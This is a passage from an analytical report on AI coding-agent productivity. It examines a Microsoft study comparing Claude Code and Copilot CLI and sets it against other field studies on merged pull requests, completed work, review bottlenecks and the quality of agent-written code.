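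Engineers who used both tools could have provided a fairer comparison, but the researchers excluded them so that they could attribute each gain to one tool. Comparing the weeks when such an engineer used only Claude Code with the weeks when the same engineer used only Copilot CLI would remove any lasting differences between the two groups. It wouldn't be a perfect test, because people switch tools for a reason.

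Excluding engineers who used both tools may also have changed one group more than the other. Claude Code required a licence, while Copilot CLI was open to engineers generally. Many people in the Copilot-only group therefore had no other terminal agent to try. Most people in the Claude-only group probably had access to Copilot CLI but didn't open it once in almost four months. If Claude Code had fewer users overall, the exclusion also removed a larger share of them, specifically those curious enough to try both tools.

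### How equally good tools can show different gains

The model treats a week with one day of use the same as a week with five. Suppose two equally effective tools each raise output by 5% in a week with one day of use, 15% with three days and 50% with five. The 15% and 50% figures are close to the study's estimates for both tools combined, and the rest of the example is invented.

| Days of use in the week | Gain with either tool | Weeks of this kind, tool A | Weeks of this kind, tool B |
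|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 15% | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 7 |
| Average over 20 weeks of use | | 11% | 25% |

In an average week of use, tool A's users open it on 2 days and tool B's users open it on 3.2 days. That difference alone is enough to produce a gap like the one at Microsoft.

The published figures suggest that Copilot CLI users may have been heavy users. For both tools combined, the gain was at most 15.0% in weeks with up to three days of use and at most 50.1% in weeks with more. If the same pattern held for the Copilot-only engineers, more than a quarter of their weeks of use must have had at least four days for their gain to average 24.9%. The Claude-only engineers could have averaged 11.4% without any such weeks. But this calculation doesn't hold if the Copilot-only engineers' gains rose faster with days of use, which they may have.

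The researchers don't report days of use for each tool. If Claude Code users were the heavier users, the gap at equal use would be even wider than the published one. The researchers could check this by estimating the curve separately for each tool with the data they already have.

### Who had Claude Code, and why they opened it

Microsoft gave out Claude Code by division and by individual licence, so comparing the tools partly means comparing divisions. One division may work on old code where a change takes a week to build and test, while another ships small updates to a web service every day. A deadline or reorganisation in one large division would also affect the two estimates differently.

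Some Claude Code users were also testing the tool for their employer. heise online's *Microsoft's unusual test* reports that when Microsoft asked Experiences + Devices to install it, the stated purpose was mainly to compare tools. An engineer who tries Claude Code on Monday to see what it can do, then works as usual until Friday, counts as using it that week but produces no extra pull requests. Enough of these weeks would lower the average gain.

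Copilot CLI's 24.9% gain may be inflated, because engineers who start using an agent without being asked may tend to do so in busy weeks. Claude Code's 11.4% gain may be less inflated, even if it includes more half-hearted use.

Job roles could matter too. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Quietly Adopts Claude Code While Marketing GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft encouraged thousands of employees, including non-developers, to use Claude Code for everyday coding. A project manager who codes occasionally could have merged enough pull requests to be in the outcomes study. If that manager used Claude Code to build a prototype for a meeting, the week would count as use but add no merged pull requests. But people who merge little code can also show very large percentage gains, so it isn't clear which way this biases the result. The researchers could rerun the comparison with software engineers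 only, as they did in the adoption study.

The researchers also counted only pull requests on Azure DevOps. This would distort the percentages if using an agent changed how engineers split their work between services. For example, an engineer who merges two pull requests a week on Azure DevOps and uses Claude Code to add a third on GitHub would show no gain. Such cases would help explain the gap only if they were more common with Claude Code, and there is no particular reason to expect that. Copilot CLI has a built-in connection to GitHub, so its users' extra work might be more likely to go uncounted.

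### The researchers' two explanations

Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result surprising and offer two hypotheses. One is that engineers "reach for the two tools for different purposes". The other is that Copilot CLI works better for Microsoft's staff because Microsoft owns GitHub but only buys Claude Code, and that ownership probably helped GitHub fit Copilot CLI to how they work.

The first hypothesis is plausible but doesn't match the sample very well, because the comparison leaves out engineers who used both tools. That excludes anyone who picks Claude Code for a difficult redesign and Copilot CLI for a quick fix. The difference in tasks would have to come from the jobs the two groups do, or from Claude Code users who kept their small tasks for Copilot in the editor.

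If Claude Code users took on larger tasks, their pull requests should touch more files and take longer to complete in weeks when they used the tool. The gap between the two tools should then shrink when the researchers compare pull requests of similar size. Microsoft can easily check this, since Heilman and colleagues already sorted its pull requests by number of files.

Rajesh Jha's memo gives the second hypothesis some support, because he cited this kind of fit as a reason for dropping Claude Code. But he was justifying a decision, and he mostly described what Microsoft could do with Copilot CLI, so the memo is weak evidence about what the tool did between January and April.

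Copilot CLI could have benefited from being customised for Microsoft's codebases. At its general release, GitHub said the tool could retain a codebase's conventions between sessions. Companies could also add "skill" files, which contain instructions for specialised work and load when relevant. A Microsoft team could use one to explain how to build and test its product, information an outside model would not have. Claude Code can take custom instructions too, so any advantage would depend on how much more of this work Microsoft and GitHub had done for Copilot CLI.

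If fit explains the gap, the gap should be widest in teams that depend heavily on Microsoft's internal systems, and should have grown during the spring as GitHub responded to feedback. It should also be smaller, or reversed, at companies with no special relationship with GitHub. The study reports one average for each tool, so it doesn't show whether any of these patterns exist.

### Was it the model or the harness?

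Copilot CLI is a harness that offered Claude models throughout the study, so its larger gain does not show that another company's models outperformed Anthropic's.

Claude models were also the default in Copilot CLI. When the tool entered public preview, Willison (2025), in *GitHub Copilot CLI is now in public preview*, noted that it used Claude Sonnet 4 unless the user changed a setting, and described it as "the same basic shape as Claude Code". GitHub (2025) added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a command for switching models the following week. A later update, listed in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 0.0.413*, automatically moved users from Sonnet 4.5 to the default at the time. That was probably Claude Sonnet 4.6, which GitHub (2026) added to the tool on 17 February.

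Engineers could choose a model from OpenAI or Google instead, but many developers preferred Claude at the time. *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Gergely, 2026) surveyed readers of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, who named Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 for coding more often than all other models combined. About one in eight said they just used their company's default.

Reporting on Microsoft itself is consistent with this. According to The Indian Express, the company's internal Copilot setup chose models automatically and sent most work to Anthropic's models until Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the default in the summer of 2026. The article covers Copilot as a whole and gives no start date for that arrangement. GitHub (2026) added automatic model choice to the public version of Copilot CLI only on 17 April, 12 days before the study's data end, but Microsoft may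 have had it earlier.

In June 2025, Julia Liuson, the head of Microsoft's developer division, wrote in an internal email that Claude Sonnet 4 was Microsoft's recommended model for GitHub Copilot "based on internal benchmarks", according to a Verge report reposted by techyes.

Most Copilot CLI sessions in the study probably used a Claude model, though the researchers don't report which models people chose. The two groups may still have used different Claude models, such as the cheaper Sonnet in one tool and the stronger Opus in the other.

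That leaves the harness as a possible cause. The harness made a real difference in the Microsoft test of Copilot Chat that Endicott reported. That test used projects built with Microsoft technologies such as C#, .NET and Azure, so it is also relevant to the question of fit. But it compared two versions of Copilot, months after the study ended, and didn't include Claude Code.

Timing could also have increased Copilot CLI's measured gain. Both tools improved during the study, and the model's weekly terms don't adjust for those improvements. If people used Claude Code mostly in January and Copilot CLI mostly in April, the study would be comparing an early version of Claude Code with a later version of Copilot CLI. Comparing the tools month by month would show whether timing affected the result.

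### Developers said they preferred Claude Code

Developers favoured Claude Code in surveys from early 2026. When Gergely asked 906 readers which AI tools they most loved using, 46% named Claude Code, 19% Cursor and 9% GitHub Copilot. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports a January survey of more than 10,000 developers, in which Claude Code had the highest satisfaction of any tool, at 91%, and was the most likely to be recommended. JetBrains sells coding tools that compete with both products, so it had no obvious reason to favour Claude Code.

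Both surveys covered GitHub Copilot as a whole, which most people knew from their editor, so they don't measure opinions of Copilot CLI specifically. Copilot CLI was also still in preview when JetBrains ran its survey. Gergely found that support for Claude Code fell as companies got larger, while support for Copilot rose. However, Tessl points out that only about 16% of the respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, so roughly 145 people represent all companies of Microsoft's size.

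The Verge reported, according to The Decoder, that Microsoft's developers preferred Claude Code. That report is more directly relevant to the question, but it relies on unnamed sources and gives no figures. In the researchers' survey, however, several people said they had moved towards Copilot CLI after a company workshop, and one had stopped using Claude Code entirely.

Even if most Microsoft engineers did prefer Claude Code, they could have merged fewer extra pull requests with it than with Copilot CLI. People may like an agent because it helps them understand unfamiliar code, which produces no pull request, or because it fixes a bug that would have taken them all week, which produces one. A tool that is merely convenient for small fixes could produce five.

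Some use also had little to do with getting work done. Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that Microsoft had had an internal dashboard of its heaviest AI users since January. One engineer there admitted to inflating their usage so they wouldn't seem behind, by asking the AI to prototype features they never meant to build and by using the agent when working by hand would have been faster. Weeks like that lower the measured gain for whichever tool the engineer used, and they aren't evidence of which tool people like.

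### Microsoft owns one of the tools

A result that favours the employer's own product deserves extra scrutiny, but it isn't evidence that the researchers were biased. They disclosed the connection, said the ranking surprised them, and suggested that it might hold only for Microsoft employees, which makes the result less useful for advertising Copilot CLI. Their data also ends before Microsoft began moving people off Claude Code, so forced switching didn't affect the comparison.

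The best way for Microsoft to address its conflict of interest would be to publish how many engineers were in each group, which divisions they came from, and how many days a week they used their tool. Outsiders could then judge the ranking much better.

Microsoft could learn more from an experiment in which several hundred engineers with access to both tools used one for a month and then the other, in random order, with the same Claude model in both. Each engineer's results could then be compared across the two tools, and neither the model nor the engineers' own choice of tool could explain a difference. If Copilot CLI still showed a larger gain, the harness would be the likely reason. Another company would have to run the same experiment to find out whether that advantage came from Copilot CLI's fit with Microsoft's systems.

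## What have trials and other field studies found?

Other studies of AI coding tools have found anything from a 19% slowdown to a doubling of output. Microsoft's 24% gain is well inside that range and close to the 26% gain in the largest set of randomised trials, although those trials tested a much older kind of tool. The Microsoft gain is more unusual for how long it lasted than for its size. In several studies of public GitHub projects, early gains shrank within a few months.

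### Company trials of code completion

Cui and colleagues combined the results of three company experiments, including the one that began at Microsoft in 2022. The experiments included 4,867 developers in total, and those who used GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks, measured in pull requests.

The 26% and 24% figures measure different gains. The first compares code completion with no Copilot, while the second compares command-line agents with the AI that engineers already had. If both figures were right for the same engineers, the two steps together would raise output by about 56%.

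The individual experiments were less clear than the combined result. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises an earlier report on two of them, which estimated that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues list that report among the trials that found no significant change in merged pull requests. Both descriptions can be right, because a noisy trial can have a central estimate near 20% and a margin of error that includes zero.

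Murphy-Hill and colleagues put a second trial, *Dear Diary* (2025), in the same group. It randomly assigned AI coding tools to developers at Microsoft, and its lead author was Jenna Butler, one of the three researchers behind the 2026 study. Murphy-Hill and colleagues give no estimate or interval for the trial, so readers can't tell from their summary whether it ruled out a gain of 20% or was too small to detect one.

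Low take-up makes such trials noisier. According to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), only 44% of the developers who were given an AI tool in one large field experiment adopted it in the first 29 weeks. Researchers then have to estimate the effect of using the tool from the effect of offering it. If the offer raised the group's output by 11% and had no effect on the 56% who didn't adopt the tool, the users' output must have risen by 25% (11% divided by 0.44). That division also more than doubles any error in the 11% estimate.

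### METR's slowdown, and why it was hard to repeat

The best-known negative result comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers described each task before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, between February and June 2025.

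Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Since people can misjudge both the direction and the size of the effect, there is good reason not to rely on the Microsoft survey, in which engineers said they were completing more pull requests.

The setting was hard for early-2025 models. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years, so they often had knowledge of the code that the AI lacked. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for newer models or less familiar code.

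METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and the newer agents. For the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial, AI changed task time by −18% [−38%, +9%]. For the 47 new recruits, the change was −4% [−15%, +9%]. Both central estimates are now speedups, but neither is clearly different from zero.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would make them do half their tasks without it, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

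Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, five would take 2 hours each and the other five would take 9 hours each, so AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer kept the first five tasks out of the trial, the researchers would measure a saving of only 10%, from 50 hours to 45.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it by hand, and one finished none of those tasks.

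METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none. The second design would stop developers from picking their tasks, but METR expects even more of them to refuse to take part. A company adding a new agent has an easier option, because its control group can keep using its existing AI tools instead of going back to working by hand.

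### Open-source projects where the gain faded

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it. The study dated each project's adoption by its first Cursor configuration file.

Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, then the gain disappeared. The average increase over the whole period after adoption was 2.6%, which was not statistically significant. Lines of code added followed the same pattern, with a much larger initial increase.

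The effect on the code lasted longer. In Cursor projects, warnings from an automated checker for possible bugs, security problems and hard-to-maintain code rose by 30%. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both are project totals, so they go up when developers add more code of the same quality. After adjusting for the size of the codebase and other changes in the project, the researchers found no significant rise in warnings but still found about 9% more complexity, so most of the 42% came from having more code.

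More complex code slows later work, and He and colleagues think this is partly why the gain from Cursor faded. By their estimates, though, complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300% to cancel the gain. They also suggest that many developers got excited about the tool, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, which fits this explanation. But people also tend to edit configuration files in months when they are working on the project a lot.

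In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied similar methods to agents that open pull requests themselves, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Most of the projects started using them in mid-2025. Commits rose by 36% in projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool, and by 3% in projects that had already used an AI editor.

Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their editors for years. If the same pattern held for them, Claude Code and Copilot CLI should have added very little.

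The 3% is a rough estimate. It comes from only 117 projects and 73 controls, and the published standard error implies an interval from about −14% to +23%. Projects with an earlier AI editor were also much more popular than those without one and handled about three times as many pull requests, so their maintainers may have had less room to accept more. The study is a good reason to expect smaller gains from a second AI tool, but it doesn't contradict a gain of around 20%.

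Complexity rose in both groups, by 35% in the first and 43% in the second. In the second group it was already rising two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't be the whole cause. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their own study may miss added complexity.

In the third study, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Alexander Quispe and Kevin Xu followed 5,346 GitHub developers who adopted Claude Code between April 2025 and January 2026. Before adoption, these developers averaged about 11 commits a month. They made 35 more than expected in the month they adopted Claude Code, 21 more in the next month and 12 more in the month after. They also worked in 2.5 more programming languages than expected in the first month, compared with an average of about one before adoption.

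About half of the extra commits in the first month carried no mark showing that Claude had helped write them. Developers can remove the mark, so Claude may still have helped with some of these. But the pattern could also arise if people install Claude Code when they start a new project and also write a lot of its code by hand. The later fall in commits could then be the usual slowdown after a project's early work.

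In the version that the Microsoft paper cites, Quispe's *Coding Beyond Your Training* reported 41 extra commits a month and examined whether Claude Code "causally expands" what developers can do. The July 2026 revision more cautiously describes its estimates as associations, because adoption may coincide with new projects.

### Companies using agents in 2026

The company study by He and colleagues, which found a 27% rise for ordinary individual contributors, is the closest match to Microsoft's setting. The researchers followed the same developers for 28 months, and by the end AI tools were writing most of their code. Like Microsoft, they dated adoption from the tools' own records rather than guessing from files left in a project.

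The 27% is close to Microsoft's 24%, but the company's target of doubling merged pull requests may have led some developers to split their work into smaller pieces.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, published in November 2026, found that developers' output barely changed with the benchmark scores of their AI models. Weekly merged pull requests changed by +2.4% [−4.9%, +10.2%]. The interval includes a useful gain, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better model will automatically lead to more merged code. Demirer and colleagues, however, saw commits jump after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Making an unreliable agent reliable may matter more than slightly improving a model's test scores.

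### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Tool and period | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot code completion, from 2022 | 4,867 developers at three companies | Pull requests | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor, February–June 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Time per task | 19% longer |
| METR | Newer agents, from August 2025 | 57 open-source developers | Time per task | 18% shorter for returning developers, 4% for new ones, neither significant |
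| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024–2025 | 806 open-source projects | Commits per project | +55% in the first month, +3% on average |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Several agents, mostly from mid-2025 | 518 open-source projects | Commits per project | +36% without an earlier AI editor, +3% with one |
| *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* | Claude Code, 2025–2026 | 5,346 GitHub developers | Commits per month | 35 more in the first month, 12 more in the third |
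| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, January–April 2026 | Early adopters at Microsoft | Merged pull requests | +24% |

The studies disagree partly because researchers measured different things. In METR's first trial, tasks took longer when developers could use AI, but the developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work, which would have looked like a large gain in a study that counted lines.

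Developers can also merge more pull requests while taking longer on each task, if they run several tasks at once. For example, a task might take 2 hours by hand, while a developer using agents runs two side by side and finishes both after 3 hours. Each task then takes 50% longer from start to finish, but the developer completes a third more tasks per day. Engineers in the Microsoft survey described working this way, so a slowdown on single tasks could coexist with a rise in merged pull requests.

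The unit being measured also affects the result. The Microsoft researchers followed people who used an agent, while the Cursor study measured whole projects, including contributors who may never have used Cursor. If one Cursor user makes a fifth of a project's commits and gains 24%, the project's total rises by less than 5%.

AI also seems to raise productivity less in companies and open-source projects than in laboratory experiments. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 productivity studies from 2022 to 2025. To combine studies of time with studies of commits, they expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much developers or projects normally vary. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations overall, 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source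 projects. Of the three settings, only laboratory experiments showed a gain clearly above zero.

Laboratory tasks suit AI unusually well. In one experiment, developers with Copilot built a simple web server 56% faster, but the task was short, self-contained and similar to a lot of code in models' training data. The company figure is based on only three studies, so it's too uncertain for us to infer much about Microsoft.

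Maier and colleagues also found that the pooled gain stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of gains. I don't think their data can show this for agents, because a running average of every study so far changes slowly and the most common tool in their sample was GitHub Copilot.

 Few of the studies covered command-line agents at all.

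Another possibility is that AI helps with new code but not old code. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of the field, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest that gains shrink or reverse on mature codebases, and that this explains most of the disagreement between studies. It would fit METR's first trial, where developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. But much of Microsoft's code is old and very large, and its early adopters still merged more pull requests. Either the agents of 2026 work better on such code, or the extra pull requests came mostly from newer projects. The Microsoft study doesn't separate these two explanations.

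### Why did Microsoft's gain last when Cursor's faded?

Murphy-Hill and colleagues give two reasons. They studied newer tools, and they followed the same people over time. The first is plausible, but the second doesn't explain the Cursor result well.

The Microsoft researchers argue that a project's average gain falls as Cursor spreads from keen early users to less interested colleagues. They credit their within-person model with ruling this out at Microsoft, but the actual reason is that their monthly figures follow a fixed group of early adopters. That doesn't show that the spread to less interested users caused the gains to fade in the Cursor projects.

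The Cursor researchers counted each project's total commits, not the average gain per user. Suppose two keen developers each make 5 extra commits a month with Cursor, and a third starts using it later and makes 1 extra. The average gain per user drops from 5 to 3.7, but the project's total gain rises from 10 to 11. Late users could reduce the total gain only if they made fewer commits with Cursor than without it.

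Many of the projects also had few colleagues for Cursor to spread to, since the median project had three contributors. The gain still faded in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. The mix of projects also changed little in the early months after adoption, because the last ones adopted Cursor in March 2025 and the data run to August.

The case for newer tools is stronger. Agents and models improved a lot between early 2025 and early 2026, and METR's two trials also support this explanation. The move from the editor to the terminal probably matters less, because Claude Code users' extra commits also shrank quickly in 2025. He and colleagues found the same decline in projects that adopted Cursor before it gained agent features and in those that adopted it afterward, so having an agent wasn't enough to sustain the gains.

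The difference between a company and an open-source project could matter just as much. A volunteer who gets frustrated with a tool can drop it or leave the project, while a Microsoft engineer has a manager, colleagues who use the tool and a job that involves merging code every week. According to He and colleagues, companies may sustain use for reasons like these, and mandatory reviews and testing may stop bad code from piling up.

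Microsoft's gain may also have been about to fade. Murphy-Hill and colleagues argue that four months was long enough to see a decline like Cursor's. But Agarwal and colleagues found that in projects that already had an AI editor, commits stayed 16% to 28% above the expected level for the first three months. Commits then fell back to about the expected level, and were roughly 35% below it by the sixth month after adoption. On that timetable, Microsoft's early adopters would have kept their gain through March and lost it in April. The Microsoft study reports those two months as a single average, so the loss might not be visible.

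## Do more merged pull requests mean more or better software?

More merged pull requests probably mean more software, but the amount of finished software seems to grow more slowly than the number of pull requests. In a study of 718 firms, coding agents raised pull requests by 23% but had no clear effect on the number of tasks and projects that teams completed. Agent-written code on GitHub needed more bug fixes after merging than human-written code did, though the difference was small in absolute terms. Microsoft's researchers measured neither finished products nor defects, so the 24% increase doesn't show whether Microsoft got more or better software.

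### What the count includes and leaves out

Murphy-Hill and colleagues concede that merged pull requests "reward small, frequent PRs" and that their study may have missed harm to quality. They call quality the pressing open question and say researchers still have no agreed way to measure it.

The number of merged pull requests can rise without more useful work, most simply when engineers split one change into three. The earlier Microsoft study of Copilot in the editor found little sign of this splitting, but the researchers haven't published the same check for command-line agents.

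The extra pull requests may also be worth less than the others. Before they had agents, engineers presumably did their most valuable work first. With an agent, they can also do jobs that weren't worth an hour by hand, such as renaming a confusing variable. But some engineers in the Microsoft survey said agents let them make large changes they would never have attempted otherwise, and those could be worth more than average.

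Rework also raises the count, because a faulty change and its repair count as two pull requests. Suppose an engineer merges 10 pull requests a month, one of which repairs earlier work. With an agent, the engineer merges 12.4, of which 2.5 are repairs. The count rises 24%, but new work rises only 10%, from 9 pull requests to 9.9.

Developers may also change how they work when they know their pull requests are being counted, for example by splitting the same work into more of them. The company that He and colleagues studied aimed to double merged pull requests, but the added pull requests were larger than before, and a higher share of them were features and bug fixes. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention no such target at Microsoft, so this is less of a concern there.

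A count of pull requests doesn't show whether developers worked faster or just longer. Scientific American describes a report by Multitudes, a company that tracks software teams, on more than 500 developers. They merged 27.2% more pull requests but also made 19.6% more commits outside their ordinary working hours.

The count also leaves out a lot of useful work. An engineer who spends a week on a design that saves the team a month of coding merges nothing that week. Finding a serious bug in a colleague's code doesn't add to an engineer's count either. Engineers in the Microsoft survey used agents to analyse documentation and build prototypes, and much of that work may never have reached a pull request. The 24% could therefore understate what some people gained.

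### More pull requests, but no clear rise in completed work

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared the code engineers wrote with the work their firms finished. They used records of about 300 million work events from 718 firms and roughly 700,000 workers, from January 2021 to March 2026. The records covered code, calendars, staffing, AI tool use, and tasks in programs such as Jira, where teams list their work. An "issue" in Jira is a single task, which the researchers counted as resolved once its code was in use. An "epic" is a whole feature or project.

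Chen and Stratton compared the change in each firm's output after it adopted AI tools with the change over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is fair only if output at these firms would have changed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials took, which has little to do with how fast a firm was growing. That is plausible, although a firm with big plans for the year might speed up its approvals. The design avoids one of the main problems with the Microsoft study, where individual engineers could start using an agent just as they became busy.

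After firms adopted agents, lines of code added rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants had much smaller effects, of 12%, 9% and 5%. Of these, only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

Resolved issues and epics rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but not by a statistically significant amount. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, so completed work grew at most about half as much as pull requests. The number of issues could have stayed flat because each one had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change.

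A firm might also finish the same amount of work with fewer engineers, which would still be a gain. If 10% fewer engineers resolved the same number of issues, output per engineer would be up 11%. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimate for engineers is too noisy to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

Chen and Stratton's 23% is an average over whole firms, including engineers who never opened an agent, while Microsoft's similar figure of 24% covers only early adopters.

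### Review as a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code changes needed revisions, and reviewers left more comments.

In their model of software production, AI affects both the amount and the quality of the code engineers produce. A queue for review can form either because there is more code to read or because worse code takes longer to read and send back.

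Suppose a team submits 80 pull requests a week, and its reviewers have 50 hours a week to review them. At 30 minutes each, they can review up to 100. Agents raise the number submitted by 23%, to about 98. If a review still takes 30 minutes, the reviewers can handle them all. But if the new code needs more discussion and a review takes 36 minutes, they can handle only 83, about 4% more than the team completed before.

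In this example, the team has enough reviewers for the extra volume, and the drop in quality causes the queue. The rise in revisions matters because if agents had only added volume, reviewers would have had more to read but no reason to send a larger share of it back. But larger changes might also need more revisions, so the rise doesn't prove that the code was worse.

### From lines of code to releases

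Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases (published versions of the software). The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to similar developers who hadn't adopted.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Claude Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
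| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +981% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +288% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +199% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +146% |
| Projects contributed to | +14% | +26% | +49% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +29% |

The middle column combines several tools, including Claude Code. The percentages are very large partly because they are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who went from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time professional. The way the gains shrink from stage to stage is more informative about Microsoft than their size.

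Agents tend to write wordier code than people, which inflates the figures for lines and perhaps files. Demirer and colleagues point out that this can't explain the smaller gains at later stages, because the length of the code doesn't affect the number of releases. They also considered whether developers had started submitting work in smaller pieces, which would make the number of pull requests rise faster than the amount of work in them and could explain part of the drop from 65% to 20%. They found that the average commit didn't get smaller, which counts against this explanation, but they don't report the same check for pull requests.

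Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to ship. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor $A$ and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage grows by:

$$\frac{y'}{y} = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how heavily the stage depends on what it receives rather than on the effort people add. The elasticity $\sigma$ measures how easily either can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is below 1, extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Demirer and colleagues fitted the formula to the autocomplete results and got $\theta \approx 0.75$ and $\sigma \approx 0.25$, so $\rho \approx -3$.

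Microsoft's 24% increase makes $A$ equal to 1.24. The formula gives a rise of about 16% in projects, the next stage, and about 11% in releases. Even an unlimited supply of pull requests would raise projects by only 59%, because that stage also requires human work.

These numbers illustrate the argument and don't predict what happened at Microsoft. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and fitted it to people who used autocomplete in 2022. Agents can also help with later stages, for instance by summarising a change for its reviewer. Agents increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicted from lines of code alone.

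Release counts can miss an increase in output, because a team that publishes a new version every month will still publish one a month if each version contains 24% more. The release figures also cover just 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 Claude Code users, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for people who had released something in the weeks before adoption.

The researchers also looked at app stores. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't increase, and the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps were worse, or users had trouble finding them. This is weak evidence about Microsoft, whose products already have hundreds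 of millions of users and whose apps the researchers left out of the data.

### What happens to agent-written code after merging

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They identified agents' commits from the author's name or a signature in the commit. They tracked every added line until a later commit changed or removed it, and classified that later commit as a bug fix, a new feature, cleanup or another kind of change. They compared agent and human lines, adjusting for the project and the type of file.

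Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones (an estimated 11% higher [-15%, +45%]). But agent-written lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate [+5%, +112%], mostly for bugs. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. People made more than half of the fixes to agents' code, and agents made the rest.

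Xia and Miller also ran automated security scanners on each commit. Agents introduced 14% more possible weaknesses per line of source code than people did. For serious weaknesses, the difference was 51%. Scanners raise false alarms, so some of these may have been harmless.

The true difference in bug fixes could be larger or smaller than 49%. Some of the "human" code was probably written with AI help that left no trace, which would make the measured difference too small. But if developers gave agents more of the new features to write, that code would probably have more bugs whoever wrote it, and adjusting for file type wouldn't correct for this.

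If these rates applied at Microsoft, bug fixes would cancel only a small part of a 24% gain, because the difference is 1.3 lines in every 100 and most fixes are routine. But a bug that takes down a service or exposes customers' data can outweigh the value of months of extra output, and counting lines or pull requests would not measure that harm.

Review seems to help. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, agent-written lines needed more changes relative to human-written ones. This relative rate was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. This is an association, not proof of cause, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained just 6% of the variation between projects when taken together.

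Agents might also lower quality by making developers careless. Awan (2026) tested this by comparing 11 measures of how 669 developers in 103 projects coded, tested and reviewed before and after they began working with agents. The control group was 228 developers from projects with no agent activity. After adoption, developers put as much effort into coding as before, their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved a little.

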